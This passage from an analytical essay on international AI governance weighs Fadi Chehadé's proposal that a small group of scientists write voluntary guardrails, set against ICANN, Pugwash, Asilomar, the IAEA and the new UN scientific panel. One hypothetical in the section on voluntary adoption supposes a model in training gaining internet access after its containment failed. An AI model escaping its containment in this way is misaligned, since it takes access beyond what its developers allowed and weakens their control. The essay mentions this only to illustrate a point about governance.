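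Bekele also objects that ICANN gives poor remedies to those it has wronged. She cites an applicant that won an independent review and $235,000 in fees but still did not get the domains it wanted. She is not a neutral witness, because her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, fought ICANN for the .africa domain. It won its review but, by her account, never got a trial on evidence of staff misconduct. A handful of disputes cannot establish her claim that the system excludes people by design. Her practical point is still good, because any AI body able to keep a company out of a market would need an appeal process that can change the result.

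Wolfgang Kleinwächter sees a similar limit to the internet model, though he is much friendlier to it. He sat on ICANN's board while Chehadé was chief executive and later served as an ambassador for the NETmundial Initiative. His statement to a UN consultation, published in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* in 2026, keeps three principles from internet governance: all groups should take part, they should share rules and decisions, and they should treat technical and political questions together. But he says AI differs from the internet in its greater risks and its autonomy. Engineers could run the internet from day to day without great danger, he argues, but AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance" did. He has in mind a weapon that identifies a person and decides to kill.

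Charles Mok, a former chair of ICANN's user organisation for Asia and the Pacific, questions whether AI has anything that people must hold in common. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he observes that domain names have to be unique. This gives ICANN a task and an income from fees on names, some of which it spends on open participation. AI has no comparable resource. People once wanted "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants a single AI for the whole world. Governments that would regard a split internet as a disaster often see a national AI system as protection for their language and independence. The fear of a divided root, which helped Chehadé bring governments and engineers together in 2013 and 2014, has no equivalent in AI.

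Bekele read Mok as recommending ICANN as a model for AI governance, but Mok replied that he was not. She then cited a July 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model", so he seems to have become more sceptical. He still wants AI governance to copy one feature of internet governance by giving people outside governments and large companies a share of the power.

In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) is mainly concerned that AI lacks a common aim. He argues that governments disagreed bitterly about censorship and surveillance, but the internet's builders agreed that networks should be able to connect, and the institutions grew up around that goal. There is no agreement on whether to speed AI up, restrain it or distribute it more widely. Komaitis nevertheless wants companies, engineers and civil society to share responsibility with governments instead of merely being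 consulted. He may be too pessimistic about agreement on the worst dangers. Mulgan and colleagues note that no country benefits from AI that is out of control, and rivals can agree to prevent a disaster without agreeing on anything else. But that would justify cooperation only on a short list of dangers, which is a much smaller undertaking than governing AI as a whole.

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, give the fullest defence of the network approach. One of them, Andrew Wyckoff, had preferred a different model in 2019 from the one closest to Chehadé's. They argue that consolidating AI governance would be premature, and that overlapping forums can adapt, keep working when one fails, and serve as natural experiments. They cite ICANN as proof that self-organising governance can last internationally, but concede that AI raises far broader public policy questions,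 so policymakers must play a larger part.

Their best example is a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of rich democracies adopted in late 2023. It built on voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from companies. Within about a year, 49 other governments had joined a group supporting it, and the OECD had developed a system for companies to report on what they were doing. That is fast by diplomatic standards, and it happened without a central authority. But governments led the process, and Kerry and colleagues attribute its progress partly to the G7 countries' jurisdiction over the companies. The example is therefore better evidence for networks of states than for self-government like ICANN's.

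Another limit of their argument from redundancy is that it applies only where one success is enough. If one cable fails, data can take another route. Similarly, if one forum fails to produce a good safety test, another may succeed and everyone can use the result. But a single country that lets its developers release a dangerous model can defeat all the others' efforts to keep it out of circulation.

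None of the three CircleID articles mentions Chehadé. Bekele was answering Mok, Mok was answering another writer, and Kleinwächter was addressing the UN. Their objections count against the part of the 2023 essay that presents the internet's institutions as a model for regulating AI, but not against its call for a hierarchical institution. In making that call, Slaughter and Chehadé move further from the internet model than Kerry and colleagues, who want to keep AI governance distributed.

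## Putting scientists first, 2024 to 2026

Nine months after his essay with Slaughter, Chehadé proposed a simpler procedure in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), which *Fortune* published on 26 April. At most two dozen independent scientists would meet to write what he called guardrails, limits that would contain AI's risks without losing its benefits. Companies would adopt the guardrails voluntarily, and governments would enforce them by law "only when necessary".

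### The argument for scientists

Chehadé turns to scientists after ruling out governments and companies. He argues that governments are too slow and that their laws stop at borders AI crosses easily. Companies are competing with billions of dollars at stake, so safety is a low priority for most of them. He also thinks these two groups most need restraining, because either could use AI for surveillance, warfare or control of the public. Scientists understand their inventions and, in his view, have already tamed nuclear weapons, genetic research and the internet. His chief worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to far surpass human intelligence and give whoever controls it enormous influence.

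People who understand an invention can answer only some of the questions involved in setting guardrails for it. A biologist and a computer scientist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, but everyone who would be exposed to that danger should have a say in whether faster drug research justifies it. The experts also disagree about the danger itself. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind today's AI, but by 2024 Hinton and Bengio were warning of catastrophe while LeCun dismissed such fears. A meeting of two dozen people could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on who was invited, and Chehadé does not say who would choose them.

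Chehadé wants participants shielded from commercial and geopolitical pressure, and his model is Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. This standard conflicts with his reason for choosing scientists, which is their inside knowledge. AI companies keep the details of their strongest models secret, so researchers' knowledge soon goes out of date after they leave. A panel of outsiders would need a right to inspect the models, and only the companies or a government could grant it.

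### From a broad movement to a small meeting

In 2023 Slaughter and Chehadé wanted a movement of scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians "from every continent". The group proposed in the 2024 essay would include only scientists, from the main countries that develop advanced AI, which would leave out most of Africa and Latin America. The 2023 movement would have connected existing initiatives and helped carry out what they agreed, whereas the 2024 group would write a framework itself.

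Civil society, a full participant in the multistakeholder model, has no role in the 2024 essay. The essay mentions the public only as people whom the choice of scientists must reassure. Chehadé also leaves out the hierarchical institution and relies instead on governments to enact the scientists' framework, but he does not explain how they would act together.

Chehadé keeps the part of his older plan in which experts draft norms, companies adopt them voluntarily, and law comes last. *Digital Norms*, however, allowed the experts to include officials and campaigners. In 2024 he asks governments and companies to "first make space" for scientists, which would allow others to join later. He does not renounce the older plan or mention the change from 2023.

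Chehadé is concerned that governments are among the most likely to misuse AI. For that concern, the missing institution matters more than the missing participants, because somebody has to enforce the guardrails against governments, and a national law does little to restrain the government that controls it.

### Pugwash and the arms treaties

Chehadé credits the meeting of 22 scientists at Pugwash in July 1957 with laying the foundations for the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The meeting brought Soviet and American scientists together during the Cold War, but it was less independent than he wants an AI meeting to be. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it and lent his lodge, and the Soviet scientists needed Moscow's permission to attend.

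Governments were already working on the problem. They had negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, and it came into force in the same month as the Pugwash meeting. Ireland began to press for a non-proliferation agreement at the UN in 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. States created these obligations and provided the inspectors, though scientists supplied much of the knowledge.

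Pugwash's part in the test ban shows that such meetings can produce useful proposals but cannot make governments accept them. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed, automatic stations that would detect underground explosions, making it harder to cheat on a ban. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

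An earlier episode that Chehadé does not mention is closer to his plan. In 1946 a small American group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted a proposal for an international authority to own or control dangerous nuclear activities. The US government presented a revised version to the UN, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the experts' early drafting did not prevent the arms race.

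Treaties also depend on the continued support of the states that made them. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the Arms Control Association notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. That year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document, after negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft.

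### Asilomar and the DNA rules

Chehadé's best precedent is the Asilomar conference. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be riskier.

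The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had helped pay for the conference, convened its own advisory committee the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines. University laboratories had to follow them or risk losing federal grants, but private companies were free to ignore them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted rules that also covered companies, so it passed an ordinance in 1977.

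Asilomar supports Chehadé on the order of events: scientists noticed the danger, stopped, and wrote the first rules, and officials built on their work. It is a weaker precedent for governing companies. Genentech, the first big firm in the field, was not founded until 1976, and the people at Asilomar mostly relied on public grants. AI's leading developers rely on private investment, so no agency can discipline them by withholding a research grant. Asilomar's organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Surveillance and warfare, two of the misuses that worry Chehadé most, are closer to those excluded topics.

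### The internet's protocols

Chehadé's third example is the work of Vint Cerf and other engineers on the internet's protocols. Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the basic protocols in 1973 and 1974. Kahn worked for the US Defense Department's research agency, which also paid for Cerf's work at Stanford. The Department ordered every computer on its ARPANET network to switch to the new protocols by 1 January 1983, and in 1982 the network's managers temporarily blocked the old protocol to hurry those that had not yet switched. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation chose the same protocols for the network it built for universities.

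Most of the internet's later growth came from voluntary adoption, but a government had financed the design and compelled the first large group of users to adopt it. Slaughter and Chehadé acknowledged in 2023 that the internet's founders had US government support, but Chehadé left this out in 2024.

The protocols are also a poor example of a guardrail. They carry malicious software as readily as anything else.

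### Voluntary adoption in a race

The main difficulty in the proposal is that it relies on companies to adopt safety rules voluntarily, though Chehadé says competition makes safety a low priority for most of them. These positions are compatible if companies would like to be more careful but fear falling behind. A developer that wants three more months of testing may agree to do it if its rivals do the same. But each company would then gain by cutting its own tests short while the others kept their word, so the agreement would need someone to check the tests and a penalty for cheating. Chehadé includes neither at the voluntary stage, though *Digital Norms* had asked for a means of verification.

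AI researchers had already tried something similar. In January 2017 they met at Asilomar, the site of the DNA conference, and agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed them. If Chehadé's description of the industry in 2024 is right, the principles did not stop the race they were meant to prevent.

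A developer might find that a model in training has gained access to the internet, and stop all training for two weeks while its engineers fix the flaw that allowed it. Such a pause would support Chehadé's belief that companies can restrain themselves, since the developer would lose money and time. But the developer would be acting after its containment had failed, would alone decide when the problem was solved, and could not bind its competitors. Voluntary guardrails are therefore a more credible way to handle a company's own accidents than to slow a race between companies.

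Chehadé's last resort is legislation, although he also says governments will never regulate effectively at the speed of AI. He could reasonably answer that enacting a finished framework is easier than inventing one, but someone would still have to keep the framework current, and the law would still need inspectors and courts.

His test case is the European Union's AI Act, which he thought might be outdated by the time it took effect in 2025. He had grounds for this, since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating it. But they responded by adding rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model developers applied from August 2025.

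Some of the Act's details have aged. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but developers have since found ways to improve models by having them compute for longer when they answer. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. Delay is a more serious problem. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Chehadé was right that the law would struggle to keep pace, but the Act had left the late standards to bodies in which engineers and company experts do much of the drafting.

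### Chehadé's business and his later statements

*Fortune* identified Chehadé as chairman, co-founder and managing partner of Ethos but did not mention that Ethos is a private equity firm. His business gives him an interest in how freely companies may use AI. That interest does not make his argument wrong, and he was calling for limits on the industry, but he would not meet the standard of independence he sets for the scientists.

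Chehadé described the business in the undated *American Dreams* interview, which was online by November 2024. Its place in GROCO's *Articles & Videos*, just after a report on an event of 15 May 2024, suggests a date soon after the *Fortune* essay. He told GROCO that his firm does not buy technology companies but helps businesses in fields such as insurance and logistics use digital tools. A few minutes later he said he was in talks to buy an "AI cyber company".

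His reason was that generative AI would strengthen attackers as well as defenders. Security software mostly looks for known patterns, he said, and if attackers use AI to change those patterns constantly, only another AI can keep up. This account is plausible, and it shows a limit of voluntary guardrails, since criminals will not adopt them. According to GROCO's summary, he also called for experts to create guardrails together, but the published transcript contains no such passage. He also recalled studying AI at Stanford under John McCarthy, who coined the term, though his degree there was in engineering management.

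There is no known statement by Chehadé on AI governance from 2025 or 2026. Doha Forum's profile, *Fadi Chehade*, describes him as an investor, a former head of ICANN and chairman of the PAX Foundation, which promotes economic revival and cross-border cooperation in the Levant. The profile mentions no work on AI by him or the foundation. It is therefore unknown whether he still holds his 2024 position.

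### Scientists' meetings and the UN panel

When Chehadé called for a Pugwash conference on AI, similar meetings were already taking place. Senior researchers from China and the West had met in England in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024 to discuss AI's gravest risks. They met again in Venice that September, and Gardels discusses that meeting alongside the story of Pugwash in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The attendees included Bengio, Stuart Russell, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. In *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) counted a dozen top scientists behind the resulting appeal.

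The group was small, international and scientific, as Chehadé had wanted. But it asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on verification. It did not write voluntary rules for companies, and its members evidently thought they needed governments from the start.

Pugwash has moved towards the broader membership described in the 2023 essay. In July 2026 it helped organise a meeting near Rome on AI and nuclear war that brought together Nobel laureates, weapons experts, AI companies, AI workers and religious leaders. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), the participants discussed AI in nuclear command and the danger of escalation at "machine speed", and launched a declaration of six principles.

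The UN has created the official counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, and the rules limit how many may share a nationality or an employer. Their job is to assess existing research on non-military AI in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel therefore resembles the information hub of 2023 more than the group of rule-writers that Chehadé wanted in 2024.

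The new panel also distributes influence differently from Chehadé's meeting, which would draw its members from the countries that already lead. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, argues that the panel can help to shift power towards poorer countries, as Cheney (2026) reports in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. Gill also helped to run the secretariat of the 2018 panel on which Chehadé sat, but this is not evidence that Chehadé's essay influenced the new panel. The UN's advisory body on AI had already suggested regular scientific assessments in December 2023.

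The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UNU-CPR's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a universal forum at the level of the General Assembly, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Thousands of people took part, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gave one session to government statements and the next to a mixed meeting. At NETmundial in 2014, by contrast, ministers queued for the microphone like everyone else. The Dialogue is more open than a treaty conference, but states control it, and it cannot bind companies or governments.

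### The case for a nuclear-style agency

Some people want an institution with more power. In April 2023, Anka Reuel and Gary Marcus proposed an International Agency for AI in *The Economist* (BBC Science Focus, *The threat of AI is real*). It would be a neutral non-profit supported by governments, companies and civil society, which made it closer to co-governance than to an inspectorate. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might need something like the IAEA. The three approaches differ mainly in what follows the experts' work.

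| | Chehadé's meeting of 2024 | UN scientific panel | Agency like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 24 AI scientists | 40 experts from many fields | Member states, with professional inspectors |
| Who chooses them | Not stated | General Assembly | Governments |
| Main product | A framework of guardrails | An annual assessment | Standards and inspection reports |
| If a company refuses | Its government may legislate | No power to act | Inspectors report; states decide on penalties |

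IAEA inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check a country's declared stocks of nuclear material. If material is missing, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could similarly check whether a developer had run the required safety tests and whether a data centre was training an undeclared model. These checks would provide the verification that Chehadé's voluntary stage lacks, and they could also apply to governments, which his 2024 plan leaves to police themselves.

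The main technical objection is that inspectors need something to count. The Arms Control Association observes that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that states can count or ban. The objection is strong for finished models, which anyone with the file can copy, but weaker for the training of the largest models, which takes many specialised chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. An agency would probably have to focus on the few developers with the largest data centres and accept that it would miss smaller ones.

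The political obstacle is larger. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. His claim that nobody meaningfully regulates either race is too strong, since the EU's rules apply to companies that sell there. But the US government voted against a panel that can only write reports, so it is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to American laboratories. Even the IAEA depends on consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

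At a Geneva summit in July 2026, Bengio warned in an interview for GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI was developing faster than the institutions responsible for it. Chehadé's proposal has the advantage of speed, because two dozen scientists could meet within weeks, while an agency would take years to negotiate. The scientists' framework could also give the agency's inspectors their first standards. But even a framework ready in months would depend on companies complying voluntarily until states agreed to enforce it.
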